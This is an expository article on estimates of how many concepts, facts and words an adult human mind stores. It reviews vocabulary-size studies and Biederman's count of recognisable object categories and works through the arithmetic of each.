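# Estimates of how many concepts and facts an adult human mind stores

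## What counts as a concept, a fact and a bit

Researchers have tried to estimate how much an adult human mind stores since at least 1879, when the English scientist Francis Galton took up the question. Linguists count the words a person knows. Psychologists count the kinds of object people can name, the pictures they can recognise and the facts they can state, while neuroscientists estimate how much information the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, could hold. These estimates use different units and different standards for "knowing" something. Depending on the study, a person may have to explain an item, name it, or only pick it out of a pair.

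In *How Big Is Human-Memory, or On Being Just Useful Enough*, the neuroscientist Dudai (1997) thought the capacity of human memory was still an enigma, partly because it is so hard to say what an item in long-term memory is. It is also hard to be sure of having measured the memory itself rather than "the occasional ability to tap it".

### Long-term memory

Psychologists usually divide memory by how long it lasts. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) reviews one such scheme, in which sensory memory keeps a nearly complete copy of what the eyes or ears take in, mostly for less than a second. Working memory holds the roughly four chunks of information that a person has in mind for 15 to 20 seconds, or longer if the person rehearses them. Long-term memory is everything the brain has kept from more than about 20 seconds ago.

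Some memory is implicit, meaning that it shows in what a person does, such as riding a bicycle, and is hard to put into words. The rest is explicit, meaning that people can bring it to mind and usually say it. Explicit memory includes episodes (the afternoon the dog ran away) and general knowledge (dogs bark), which psychologists call semantic memory. Counts of concepts and facts mostly cover semantic memory, but the two kinds overlap, since a person who remembers the afternoon also knows that the dog once ran away.

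Textbooks often call long-term memory practically unlimited. Finley writes that its capacity appears "essentially unlimited", but that the limit is how much a person can encode in a lifetime. Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*, likewise find no apparent limit on how much visual information people can store long term. The evidence for these claims is that nobody has managed to fill long-term memory. The paper *A unique neural signature of long-term memory encoding from EEG inter-electrode correlation* cites experiments in which people stored thousands of distinct objects, whereas brain signals that track the load on working memory level off at around four objects.

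So "unlimited" here means "larger than any test so far has measured". A brain is finite, and a person takes things in at a finite rate for a finite number of years. The amount an adult has stored at a given moment therefore has a definite size, however much room is left, and most of the estimates are of that amount.

### Concepts

A concept is a mental representation that lets a person treat different things as the same kind of thing, or recognise one individual thing. For example, the concept of a dog lets someone recognise both a dachshund and a Great Dane as dogs, while an owner's concept of their own dog lets them pick it out in a park full of others.

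This is close to the definition specialists accept. In *What we mean when we say semantic*, Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024) had 52 researchers from psychology, linguistics, neurology and philosophy draft and vote on definitions of 17 disputed terms. They defined a concept as a fairly stable unit of knowledge in long-term memory that people use to build more complex thoughts and to handle new instances without learning each one separately. This definition received 98 percent of the votes, with an average confidence of 90 out of 100.

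The agreement is weaker than those figures suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes it as relatively uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, but reports disagreement about what kind of thing they are. Reilly and colleagues themselves quote an old complaint by George Miller and Philip Johnson-Laird that concepts tend to be "whatever a theorist needs them to be at the moment".

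Theories of concepts disagree about what a person stores, and this can affect the count. On one theory, a person's knowledge of dogs is a prototype, a single list of typical features, each with a weight. On another, the person keeps memories of particular dogs and compares each new animal with them. A count of stored records would be small on the first theory and large on the second, even for the same person with the same abilities.

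The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers a way to avoid this problem. It uses "concept" only for the representation that refers to dogs, and "conception" for the information attached to it: typical features, remembered examples, and theories about why dogs behave as they do. An expert on dogs and someone who knows very little about them then each have one concept of a dog, and the difference in their knowledge belongs in the count of facts. The entry also excludes some things that a looser definition might include. For instance, English speakers can hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds without having a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought.

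Counting words does not settle the number of concepts either. "School" can mean a building or an institution, and people seem to have concepts they have no word for. Languages also differ in which distinctions their words make. Reilly and colleagues note that Dutch and Mandarin have separate everyday verbs for cutting with scissors and cutting with a knife. Counting words would give a Dutch speaker two items where an English speaker gets one, although both can presumably tell scissors from knives.

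### Facts

A fact, as a unit of knowledge, is one proposition that a person believes, whether or not it is true, such as "penguins cannot fly". Someone who thinks arthritis is a muscle disease has stored that proposition just as a doctor has stored the correct one, so a count of what a mind contains has to include its mistakes.

Anyone counting facts also has to decide where one proposition ends and the next begins. The sentence "Penguins are flightless birds" contains at least two claims, that penguins are birds and that they cannot fly. Counting each claim separately can double the total for the same knowledge.

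### Bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Learning how a fair coin landed gives a person one bit. The term first appeared in print in 1948, in Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon credited the word to John Tukey, who had shortened "binary digit" in a memo the year before.

Choosing among N equally likely alternatives takes log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N. The easiest way to see this is as a guessing game in which every yes-or-no question halves the field:

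- For N = 2, one question is enough: log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- For N = 1,000, ten questions will do, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 alternatives. The exact value is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits.
- For N = 40,000, fifteen questions separate only 32,768 alternatives, so the guesser sometimes needs a sixteenth. The exact value is log₂ 40,000 ≈ 15.29 bits.

Between the last two lines, the list grows fortyfold, but the number of bits per item rises by only about five. Even a large change in the number of alternatives therefore has a modest effect on the bits per item.

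When the alternatives are not equally likely, the average information is lower. It is H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of each alternative. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, applied this formula to the names that 100 English speakers gave to line drawings of everyday objects. Everyone called the banana a banana, so one more person's answer would add no information, and H was 0 bits. Only 60 percent agreed on a name for the ashtray, and H was 2.61 bits, about the same as for six equally likely names.

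The number of bits in a fact depends on the alternatives it is chosen from. If a quiz asks whether the sentence "penguins cannot fly" is true, and true and false are equally likely, the answer carries one bit. Producing the sentence by choosing three words from a list of 40,000 takes about 46 bits, at 15.29 bits a word. Real sentences take fewer bits because some words are much more common than others and each word limits which words are likely to follow.

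### Four counts of one dog

A vocabulary test gives one point for the word "dog", however much the reader knows about a particular dog. Antal and de Almeida's 100 participants all called a drawing of a dog "dog", as did the people who named the same drawing for the original picture set more than 45 years ago.

A count of everyday categories also includes one concept, "dog", but only if the reader can group an unfamiliar breed with dogs and exclude foxes. If the count includes concepts of individuals, the reader's own dog adds a second.

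The number of facts per concept depends on how researchers count them. Antal and de Almeida asked each participant for three features per drawing, such as "bark" and "fur" for a dog. They then pooled the answers and dropped any feature that fewer than three people had mentioned, which left an average of 22 features for each living thing. The average depends heavily on this cutoff. When they required five mentions, to compare 157 objects across several studies, their own average was 13.8 features per object. Two earlier studies that had shown people written words averaged 14.8 and 16.9, and one that had used colour photographs, many of them cluttered, averaged 6.7.

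These are also averages across many participants, none of whom could list more than three features of anything, so they are weak evidence of how much one person knows. In a dissent that Reilly and colleagues printed beside their definition, the cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny points out that even young children know that dogs breathe, grow and come from other dogs. A dog's owner also knows facts that no survey would collect, such as its name, its age, which neighbour it dislikes and what furniture it has damaged, so a total of sixty facts about one pet would not be surprising.

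Sixty facts at 46 bits each make about 2,750 bits, though this figure is only an illustration. It would be smaller with a code that exploited the predictability of sentences, and larger if it included things the reader would recognize anywhere but could hardly describe, such as the look of the dog's walk or the sound of its bark.

### Three choices that move every count

Recall is producing an item from memory, and recognition is identifying it when it appears. A person who cannot recall the name of their dog's vet may still recognize it immediately in a list of four. Recognition is easier partly because it requires less information. Picking the right name out of four takes two bits, so a vague memory can be enough, while recall requires picking it out of all the names the person knows.

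School learning shows the same gap between recall and recognition. In an article published by the American teachers' union AFT (2015), the average loss was about 28 percent when questions required people to recall information, and 16 percent across 52 experiments with tests such as multiple choice. Those averages mix short and long delays, so they don't show how much a given adult has kept. Woodman and Polyn describe a study in which Harry Bahrick and colleagues tested people on their high-school classmates up to 50 years after graduation. One task was to say whether a yearbook face came from their class, and another was to name the person. A researcher who counts "people known" by the first task will get a higher number than one who uses the second.

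Another choice is whether to count only what a person has stored or also what the person can work out. Most adults have stored "Paris is the capital of France". But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that someone who thinks of an animal as a whale may be disposed to infer that it is a mammal, without having a separate record for each whale. Similarly, the reader has probably never stored "the dog cannot drive a bus", yet would agree with it instantly. There is no obvious limit to the number of such propositions, and a count that includes them measures reasoning as well as memory.

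The remaining choice is whether to estimate what a person has retained or what the brain could hold. Functional content is the information a person must have retained to perform as measured, however the brain stores it. Hardware capacity is an upper limit on storage, which researchers work out from the number and precision of physical parts, such as synapses. A person may have retained far less than this limit.

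In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the computer scientist Merkle (1988) explained why estimates based on synapse counts can differ widely from those based on what people remember. The brain is highly redundant, and its large number of synapses does not show that all of them add to memory capacity. Merkle preferred the functional approach, which measures how much people remember when tested. This approach underestimates memory because it misses whatever the tests leave out. The functional estimate he discussed did not count learning to ride a bicycle, for example.

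### World models and audits

A world model is the learned internal structure that a mind or machine uses to represent and predict its surroundings. A person's world model might include the expectation that the dog will run to the door when the bell rings. It would also include what Bedny calls causal mental models, in which animals grow and gravity moves objects. An audit is an inspection of a world model's contents by people, or by tools they trust, to learn what it represents and whether any of it is wrong or dangerous. The need for an audit is clearest when a machine's knowledge is as broad as a person's. Its users can test it only in the situations they think of, so a false belief about which cleaning products are safe to mix may stay hidden until somebody asks about those products. An inspector who could read the contents directly might find the error first, and might also find accurate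 knowledge that nobody wanted the machine to have. The time this would take depends on the number of items and the size of each. The human mind is the best-studied example of a world model that broad.

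## Counting known words

Researchers have counted vocabulary more often than any other part of a person's world model. Their attempts go back to at least 1891. Milton and Treffers-Daller (2013) found in *Vocabulary size revisited* that estimates for educated English speakers could differ by a factor of 20. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted as a word and what they accepted as knowing one.

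Nobody can test an adult on every word in the language, so most researchers follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose a list of words, such as a dictionary.
2. Draw a sample from the list.
3. Test people on the sample.
4. Correct their scores for guessing.
5. Multiply the share of the sample they know by the length of the list.

### From fifty words to 215,000

Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, describe one of the highest estimates, which the psychologist George Hartmann published in 1946. Hartmann took 50 words from an unabridged Webster's dictionary, one from the same position on every fortieth page. He gave them to 106 undergraduates, who had as long as they liked to supply the meanings. On average they could define 26.9 of the 50. The dictionary had about 400,000 words, so Hartmann scaled up:

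26.9 / 50 × 400,000 ≈ 215,000 words.

Each word in his sample stood for 8,000 words in the dictionary. For a student who defined 27 of the 50, the sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points, or 28,000 words. Testing more students would not have removed this error, because they all saw the same 50 words. Choosing words by their position on the page also favours common words, because their longer entries take up more space. Nation (1993), in *Using dictionaries to estimate vocabulary size*, concluded that most published estimates were misleading because researchers had skipped necessary sampling steps.

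Sampling works well if the sample is large and random. In *Dictionary-sampling estimates of vocabulary knowledge* (Language Log, 2015), the linguist Mark Liberman simulated a person who knew about 32,000 of the 100,000 words in a dictionary, mostly the common ones. He ran 100 tests of 500 random words each. The average result was within half a percentage point of the true figure, and a single test was typically off by about 2 points, or 2,000 words.

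Even with a perfect sample, Hartmann's estimate would have been doubtful, because few people have come across that many words. Brysbaert and colleagues estimated how many different words a 20-year-old could have met. Students who wore microphones spoke about 16,000 words a day. Someone who spoke and heard 16,000 words each a day, and got all their language from conversation, would have taken in about 234 million words by the age of 20. Most of these are repeats. The number of different words in a text grows roughly as its length to the power 0.565, so doubling the text adds only about 48 percent more different words. By this formula, the 20-year-old would have met about 84,000 different strings of letters, including names, plurals and misspellings. Someone who had read at 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day since birth would have met 292,000 by the same age.

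Real students fall somewhere between these extremes, so Hartmann's students had probably never seen many of the 215,000 words. They could still define "effortlessly" if they knew "effort" and the endings "-less" and "-ly". His figure is closer to the number of dictionary entries students could work out than to the number they had stored.

### What counts as a word

Linguists get smaller numbers by counting lemmas or word families. A lemma is the uninflected dictionary form of a word, so "display" stands for "displays", "displayed" and "displaying". A word family is a base word and the words derived or compounded from it. "Help", "helpless" and "helplessly" are three lemmas but one family.

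Goulden, Nation and Read (1990), in *How large can a receptive vocabulary be?*, started from a later edition of the same dictionary, which had over 450,000 words according to its preface. Leaving out inflected forms reduced the count to 267,000 lemmas. Removing 19,000 names and 40,000 repeat entries for a spelling already on the list, such as a second "bat", left 208,000 distinct lemmas. They classed about 54,000 as base words, 64,000 as derived words and 67,000 as compounds, and could not classify the other 22,000.

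They then chose 250 base words and gave 20 university graduates lists of 50, on which the graduates marked the words they knew. The estimated vocabularies ranged from 13,200 to 20,700 base words and averaged 17,200. The graduates knew about 32 percent of the base words, whereas Hartmann's students had defined 54 percent of their sample. Part of the reason is that familiar base words tend to have many more derived words than obscure ones do.

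Many of the words in a large estimate can be derived ones, as an American test from Hartmann's time shows. According to Time's *education words*, the psychologist Robert Seashore gave college students a multiple-choice test with words from a dictionary of 450,000 and credited them with knowing 176,000, of which only 62,000 were basic words.

### What counts as knowing a word

Milton and Treffers-Daller used a harder version of the test by Goulden and colleagues. In the original, people ticked the words they knew and then had to explain only the five rarest of those. Milton and Treffers-Daller asked 178 students at three British universities for a synonym, an explanation or an example for every word, and checked the answers themselves. The 151 students who spoke only English knew an average of 9,800 word families, a little over half the earlier figure.

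Some students confidently gave wrong definitions. One thought that "nubile" meant quick on one's feet, and another that "hostile" meant to make welcome. The average student gave 4.2 wrong definitions, and each word in the main part of the test stood for 500 words, so a simple checklist would have overestimated the average student's vocabulary by about 2,000 words.

That explains less than a third of the drop from 17,200 to 9,800. The threat of checking probably made the students more cautious about what they ticked, but they were also younger. Most were in their first year at university, whereas Goulden and colleagues had tested only 20 people, all graduates over 22. So it would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to the harder test.

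The students also knew far fewer of the rarer words. They knew about 4,700 of the 5,000 most frequent words, 3,300 of the next 5,000 and 800 of the 5,000 after that. But the test had just ten words for each band, and the bands came from a 1944 frequency list, so the averages for the rarer bands depend heavily on which words were in the test.

Other studies found smaller gaps in the same direction. Milton and Treffers-Daller cite a study in which American college students reported knowing 16,785 words and could define 14,076 of them, or 84 percent. Researchers who later counted words the same way but used multiple-choice questions estimated about 12,000. A strict test can also miss real knowledge, because explaining a word is a separate skill. Many people who use "integrity" correctly would struggle to define it.

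### A test with 221,268 people

Brysbaert and colleagues wanted a list of words that a non-specialist might have some reason to know. They combined word-frequency lists with free lists for spell checkers and removed the more obscure entries. They kept "aardvark" and "zymurgy", for example, but removed "aasvogel" and "zymosimeter". The final list had 61,800 lemmas, which they grouped into 18,269 word families.

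In all, 221,268 people took the test online, in 265,346 sessions. Some people came back more than 100 times, so the researchers used only each person's first three sessions. In each session a participant saw 67 random words from the list and 33 non-words that a program had made up to look like English. The researchers warned participants that they would lose points for ticking non-words, then had them tick the words they knew.

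To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the share of non-words ticked from the share of real words ticked. Suppose someone ticks 50 of the 67 words and 1 of the 33 non-words:

50/67 − 1/33 = 74.6% − 3.0% = 71.6%

The paper gives 71.3 percent for this example because of a small division error. The correct figure is 71.6 percent, or about 44,200 lemmas in the full list.

This correction is slightly too harsh. If a person knows a share k of the words and ticks unknown words as often as non-words, at a rate f, then the share of real words they tick is h = k + (1 − k)f, which gives k = (h − f)/(1 − f). For the same person, k is 73.8 percent, or about 45,600 lemmas. Under either correction, a student who thinks "hostile" means to make welcome still gets full credit for ticking it, because it is a real word.

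One session is a rough measure of one person. Ticking a single extra non-word lowers the estimate by about 1,900 lemmas. These errors matter much less in results for large groups, which came out as follows for native speakers of American English:

| Age and rank | Lemmas known (of 61,800) | Word families known (of about 18,300) |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 5th percentile | 27,100 | 6,100 |
| 20, median | 42,000 | 11,100 |
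| 20, 95th percentile | 51,700 | 14,900 |
| 60, 5th percentile | 35,100 | 9,000 |
| 60, median | 48,200 | 13,400 |
| 60, 95th percentile | 56,400 | 16,700 |

The gap of 6,200 lemmas between the two medians amounts to about one new lemma every two days for 40 years. Brysbaert and colleagues took it as a sign that people rarely forget words altogether. However, they compared people of different ages rather than following the same people from 20 to 60. Participants also chose to take a vocabulary test for fun, and the 60-year-olds who did so may be less typical of their age group than the 20-year-olds.

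The word list starts to limit the highest scores. A 60-year-old at the 95th percentile knew 91 percent of it, so that person's score could not have been much higher even if they knew thousands of rarer words.

The number of families is low because the researchers merged words wherever they reasonably could. The family of "man" has 325 lemmas, including "repairman", "congressman" and "craftsmanship", while the family of "foramen", an opening in a bone, has four. A person who knows both families is counted as knowing 329 lemmas but only two families.

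To count inflected forms as well as lemmas, Brysbaert and colleagues multiplied the number of lemmas by 1.7, which gives a 20-year-old about 71,400 word forms. Westbury (2017), in *On How Many Words We Know*, multiplied by 2.5 and got 105,000, but took that multiplier from a dictionary that included many names. Estimates of the same young adult's vocabulary can therefore be 11,100, 42,000, 71,400 or 105,000, depending on the unit counted and the multiplier used.

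These figures are all for words that people recognise. Brysbaert and colleagues estimated that a person can use fewer than half of them. They called their own figures upper estimates because the test can count a word as known when a person knows only that it exists.

### Longer lists and other languages

The highest recent estimate is about 73,600 lemmas, for adult German speakers with an average age of 22. In *How many words do children know?*, Segbers and Schroeder took 117,000 lemmas from 500 children's books and simulated 70,000 vocabularies of different sizes, with common words more likely to be included. They counted how many of their test words each vocabulary contained to find what score to expect from a vocabulary of a given size. They then tested people with 100 words and 24 non-words and used the simulations to convert their scores into vocabulary sizes.

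That figure is based on only 30 adults, and it is right only if adults tend to know the words that are common in children's books. Nearly half of the lemmas appeared just once in the collection, so it is hard to say how common they are.

German spelling also raises the count, because German speakers write compounds such as *Bahnhof* ("train station") as one word. Segbers and Schroeder estimated that about 26,800 of the adults' lemmas were compounds and another 3,000 combined compounding with derivation. Without these, the total falls to about 43,800, very close to the American median. The closeness is partly coincidental, since the English list also has some compounds and the German total includes proper names. Spelling also can't explain why the German adults knew an estimated 33,000 lemmas with only one meaningful part, while the American 20-year-olds knew 11,100 families. Brysbaert and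 colleagues did not explain that difference.

In the more recent *Vocabulary Size of Czech Native Speakers*, Blahuš, Jakubíček and colleagues used the 100,000 most frequent dictionary forms in a large collection of Czech web pages. They split the list into four bands by frequency and had seven native speakers judge each sampled batch of 1,000 items. After removing items that later failed an expert check, they estimated that an average speaker knew at least 57,150 words. This estimate weights the four bands equally, although they differ in size. Weighting them by size lowers the figure to about 55,800.

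The Czech speakers still accepted about a third of the items in the rarest band, so a list of 150,000 would have given a higher estimate. The researchers point out that the same may be true of the shorter English list. On the other hand, most of the judges were linguistics students, who probably know more words than average.

The largest recent figures for English word families come from myvocab.info's *Vocabulary Size of English Speakers*, an online test that 29,000 native speakers had completed by October 2026. The median at age 22 was 16,000 families, and adults over 35 knew 20,300 on average. Brysbaert and colleagues reported much lower figures, 11,100 and 13,400, but the myvocab.info test groups words more loosely, which gives English at least 28,000 families. The 22-year-olds' median is 57 percent of 28,000, and the 20-year-olds in the earlier test knew 61 percent of the families it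 counted, so the two groups may well have had similar vocabularies.

Making the list longer does not fully solve the problem, because people know different rare words. Westbury describes an argument by the psychologist Michael Ramscar and colleagues that a musician and a physician may each know many words that the other does not, most of which a general test would miss. Blahuš and colleagues make the same point about mushroom experts, whose vocabularies could be thousands of words larger than any general list would show. Liberman accepts this argument. A random sample gives a good estimate of how much of a given list a person knows, but almost anyone will know several thousand words that are not on it.

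The opposite mistake is to assume that one person could know every word in a large collection of texts. *An experimental and computational study of an Estonian single-person word naming* (2025) points out that such collections pool the knowledge of many speakers, so they overstate any one speaker's vocabulary.

### From words to concepts

Understanding a word is good evidence of having a concept for it. Someone who understands "colander" can presumably recognise different colanders as the same kind of thing. This link is easiest to check for visible objects, which the vision scientist Irving Biederman counted separately, using a dictionary sample. But a vocabulary count misses some concepts that have names, counts others twice, and includes words that don't correspond to any concept.

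The 61,800 lemmas do not include expressions of more than one word. Some have meanings that nobody could work out from their parts, such as "kick the bucket". To estimate how many a person knows, Brysbaert and colleagues used another study's finding of 505 such expressions among the 5,000 most frequent words in English. That is about 10 percent, so they added 10 percent of 42,000, or 4,200. Nobody tested people on those expressions, and the ratio may differ for rarer words.

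The linguist Ray Jackendoff gave a much higher figure, about 25,000 idioms, because he thought people know roughly as many fixed phrases as single words. His colleague Igor Mel'čuk thought there might be ten times as many phrases as words. Both estimates are guesses. Church, a computer scientist who surveyed the question, noted that counts of expressions have the same problem as counts of words, since it is unclear what counts as an expression or as knowing one.

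One word can also have several meanings, such as "second", which can mean a unit of time or the one after the first. About 15 percent of the entries in the dictionary that Goulden and colleagues used repeated an earlier spelling, but two-thirds of these differed little from the entry before. Brysbaert and colleagues concluded that about 5 percent of words have clearly separate meanings. For a 20-year-old who knows both meanings of each of these words, that would add about 2,100 concepts, not counting closely related senses.

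Names are harder to count. Brysbaert and colleagues thought a person might know anywhere from a few thousand to tens of thousands. In a similar test with Dutch speakers, few knew more than 500 of 15,000 authors. The Czech judges marked about 10 percent of their 100,000 items as proper names only, but a person can recognise "Kowalski" as a surname without knowing anyone called Kowalski. A name adds a concept only if the person connects it with a particular individual, place or organisation. One name can also stand for several concepts, as when a person knows four people called Anna.

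Other words have to be subtracted from the total. A person who recognizes "zymurgy" from a crossword but doesn't know its meaning has not learned the concept of brewing chemistry from it. Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" usually share one concept. Many derived words also share a concept with their base word, since somebody who understands "effortless" learns nothing about the world from "effortlessly".

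Counting families would remove most of these duplicates, but it would also remove distinct concepts. "Teach" and "teacher" belong to one family, though teaching is an activity and a teacher is a kind of person. A congressman and a repairman are also different kinds of people. The 11,100 families are therefore too few to represent the concepts behind 42,000 lemmas.

### An adjusted range

The calculation below uses the vocabulary size of a median American 20-year-old to estimate how many concepts that person knows. Some of its figures come from the studies, and the rest are assumptions.

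| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas recognised | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Add clearly separate second meanings | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Add idioms and similar expressions | 4,200 | 25,000 |
| Subtotal | 48,300 | 69,100 |
| Keep only items whose meaning the person knows | 57% → 27,500 | 84% → 58,000 |
| Keep only items with a concept of their own | 60% → 16,500 | 85% → 49,300 |
| Add names of known individuals, places and organisations | 3,000 | 20,000 |
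| Total | about 19,500 | about 69,300 |

The 57 percent is Milton and Treffers-Daller's result divided by that of Goulden and colleagues. It is probably too low, because the people in the two studies differed and because a person who fails to explain a word may still have the concept. The 84 percent comes from the American students who could define most of the words they reported knowing. Applying either figure to idioms is an assumption.

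The share of items with a concept of their own is less certain. In the dictionary that Goulden and colleagues analysed, 64,000 of the 208,000 lemmas were derived words. In the low case, all derived words count as duplicates, which leaves 69 percent, and an assumed allowance for synonyms lowers this to 60 percent. In the high case, half of the derived words count as duplicates and there is no allowance for synonyms, which leaves 85 percent. Both shares are rough because a dictionary has a different mix of words from a person's vocabulary. The figures for names are guesses within the range that Brysbaert and colleagues suggested.

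The result is somewhere between 20,000 and 70,000 concepts with names. The extremes are unlikely, because each requires every assumption to err in the same direction. Idioms and names account for most of the gap. If the high case used the low figures for both, it would fall to about 37,500. Age matters much less. If we start from the 48,200 lemmas that a median 60-year-old knows, and again add 10 percent for expressions in the low case, the range becomes about 22,000 to 74,000.

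### Concepts without a word

Even the high case leaves out many ordinary concepts. Almost every adult knows what a washing machine is, but "washing machine" is not a lemma on the list, and its meaning is too obvious for it to count among the idioms. German speakers get credit for *Waschmaschine* because they write it as one word. There could be a great many such concepts, since the German estimate includes 26,800 compounds, and *Concreteness ratings for 62,000 English multiword expressions* (Muraki, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) covers about as many expressions as there are single words on the whole list that Brysbaert and colleagues used.

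Adding all of these expressions to the count would turn an underestimate into an overestimate. Segbers and Schroeder give the example of *Kleinkinderbaum*, a made-up word for a small children's tree, which German speakers understand at once although they cannot have stored it. A washing machine, however, is familiar and has its own look, sound and uses, so most people have probably stored a concept of it. Many expressions fall between these two cases, and a vocabulary test cannot separate those that people have stored from those they work out on the spot.

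People also have concepts for which they know no word or phrase. Blahuš and colleagues mention "f-hole", a word known mainly to people interested in violins and similar instruments. Many other people would recognise the curved openings in the front of a violin and expect to find them on other violins, so they have the concept, but they would leave "f-hole" unticked on a vocabulary test. There seems to be no estimate of how many such concepts an adult has. A vocabulary test could not provide one because it starts with words, and counting these concepts would require showing people the things themselves.

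## Counting visual object categories and faces

The best-known estimate of how many kinds of object people can recognise by sight is 30,000, from Biederman's (1987) *Recognition-by-Components*. Biederman counted suitable nouns on 30 pages of a dictionary, scaled the count up to the whole dictionary, and multiplied the result by each of two allowances he chose himself.

### The basic level

Anyone counting kinds of objects has to decide how finely to divide them, because the same thing can be a piece of furniture, a chair and a rocking chair. Biederman counted mostly at the middle level, which psychologists call the basic level. It contains the categories people usually name, such as "chair".

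The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues tested this idea in 1976. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) summarises their experiments. People who saw a rapid series of pictures mostly wrote down basic-level names, such as "table" and "bird", and less often "furniture" or "robin". They were also quickest to confirm that a picture matched a basic-level name. When asked to list the attributes of things, people listed many more for "chair" than for "furniture", but added few new ones for "kitchen chair".

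Some objects look so unlike the rest of their category that people first recognise them at a more specific level. They may know that something is a penguin before they think of it as a bird. Biederman treated such cases, including floor lamps and dachshunds, as basic-level categories too.

### From 42 nouns to 30,000 objects

Biederman needed a rough count of the kinds of object people know in order to test a theory. He proposed that people recognise an object by splitting it into simple solid shapes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and noting how these fit together. A cylinder with an arc on its side is a cup, and one with an arc on top is a pail. He called the shapes geons and thought there were only 36 of them. For the theory to work, these had to be enough to describe all the kinds of object people know.

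He had three sources for the number of basic-level categories:

- Several linguists and cognitive psychologists guessed between 300 and 1,000.
- An average six-year-old can name most of the objects they see, but knows fewer than 10,000 words. About 10 percent of these are nouns for concrete, countable things, which makes fewer than 1,000.
- A sample of 30 pages from *Webster's Seventh New Collegiate Dictionary* had an average of 1.4 suitable nouns per page.

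Biederman thought the dictionary count was the most defensible of the three. He included only nouns for concrete things that people can readily identify, and left out those that came under another noun on the list. For example, he excluded "wood thrush", because people can't readily tell one from a sparrow, but counted "penguin" and "ostrich" separately. The dictionary had 1,200 pages:

1.4 × 1,200 = 1,680 categories.

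Biederman estimated 1,600 categories from about 42 nouns, an average of 1.4 on each of the 30 dictionary pages he sampled. If such nouns are scattered at random through the dictionary, a count of 42 will typically be off by six or seven, which changes the estimate by about 260 categories. He also decided by himself which nouns qualified, and another reader might have counted more or fewer.

From these sources he concluded that there were fewer than 1,500 relatively common basic-level categories. He doubled 1,500 to 3,000, in case the estimate was too low and to allow for categories that only some people have. Then he assumed that each category had an average of ten types that people can easily tell apart by their parts:

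1,500 × 2 × 10 = 30,000 objects.

Biederman called this a liberal estimate, and his own examples suggest that ten types per category is high. He wrote that almost all natural categories, such as elephants, have only one type or a few, with dogs as a rare exception. Cups have a few types and lamps perhaps 15 or more. If a third of the categories were natural ones with a single type each, the man-made ones would need to average 14.5 types, close to his figure for lamps, for the overall average to reach ten.

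Biederman also checked whether a person could learn 30,000 objects. Someone who knows that many by the age of 18 must have learned about 4.5 a day. That seemed reasonable for a child, because it is close to the fastest rate at which children between two and six learn words, but too fast for an adult. If a six-year-old already knew 30,000, the rate would be 13.5 a day, or about one for every waking hour. This calculation tests whether the estimate is plausible, but it can't show that the true number is 30,000 rather than 10,000, because Biederman got the 4.5 by dividing 30,000 by the number of days. He nevertheless described it as a second source for the estimate.

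### Why a rough number was enough

Biederman then worked out how many objects 36 geons could describe. Two geons can form 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs. The first can be larger than the second, smaller or about the same size, which gives three options. It can also be above, below or beside the second, but he thought this mattered for only 80 percent of objects, so he counted it as 2.4 options instead of three. Three further choices, about how the geons join and on which surfaces, have two options each:

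3 × 2.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 57.6 arrangements per pair.

Two geons can form about 74,600 objects. Adding a third multiplies that number by 36 × 57.6, to more than 154 million.

The 30,000 known objects would take up about 0.02 percent of these possibilities. Even 3 million would take up only 2 percent. The argument therefore needed a number that was unlikely to be too low, and Biederman had no reason to make it more precise. Someone who wants to know how much a person has stored needs a best estimate, and for that purpose the two allowances matter a great deal:

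| Basic-level categories | 3 types each | 10 types each | 15 types each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (no allowance) | 4,500 | 15,000 | 22,500 |
| 3,000 (doubled) | 9,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| 4,500 (tripled) | 13,500 | 45,000 | 67,500 |

The highest total is 15 times the lowest, although none of the assumptions behind them is absurd. The lower half of the range seems more likely, because Biederman saw few types in most natural categories.

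The number of types also depends on which differences count. Biederman, Subramaniam and colleagues later separated three kinds of difference in *Subordinate-level object classification reexamined*. A round table and a square one differ in their large parts. Two makes of car may differ in something small, such as a logo, which people look for once they know the object is a car. Other distinctions require fine judgements of size or curvature. The ten types in the 1987 estimate differed mostly in their large parts. If logos also count, "car" alone has far more than ten types.

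### What experts add

People who know a subject well divide it more finely. Tanaka and Taylor gave 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience, two minutes to list the characteristics of each of a series of categories, including "animal", "dog", "bird", four breeds of dog and four kinds of bird. The researchers then counted the new features each person added at each level. If someone had already written "has wings" for "bird", it did not count again for "robin".

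Outside their own field, the experts, like everyone else, added many more features for basic-level categories such as "dog" or "bird" than for a particular breed or species, but within it they added almost as many for the specific kinds. In two further experiments, they used specific names such as "robin" as often as basic-level ones, and recognised the specific kinds just as fast.

A birdwatcher uses the category "robin" much as other people use "bird". Tanaka and Taylor did not count how many such categories an expert has, but expertise could change a total. Recognising 500 bird species would add a third to a count of 1,500 basic-level categories, but less than 2 percent to a count of 30,000 objects. Most adults probably have some similar expertise, in cars, plants or the tools of their trade, and a general dictionary sample misses much of it.

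### Places, materials and everything without a shape

Biederman limited his theory to concrete things with definite boundaries. He left out water, sand and snow, which he thought people recognise mainly by colour and texture. The theory also doesn't cover abstract concepts such as justice or events such as weddings, many of which appear in a vocabulary count.

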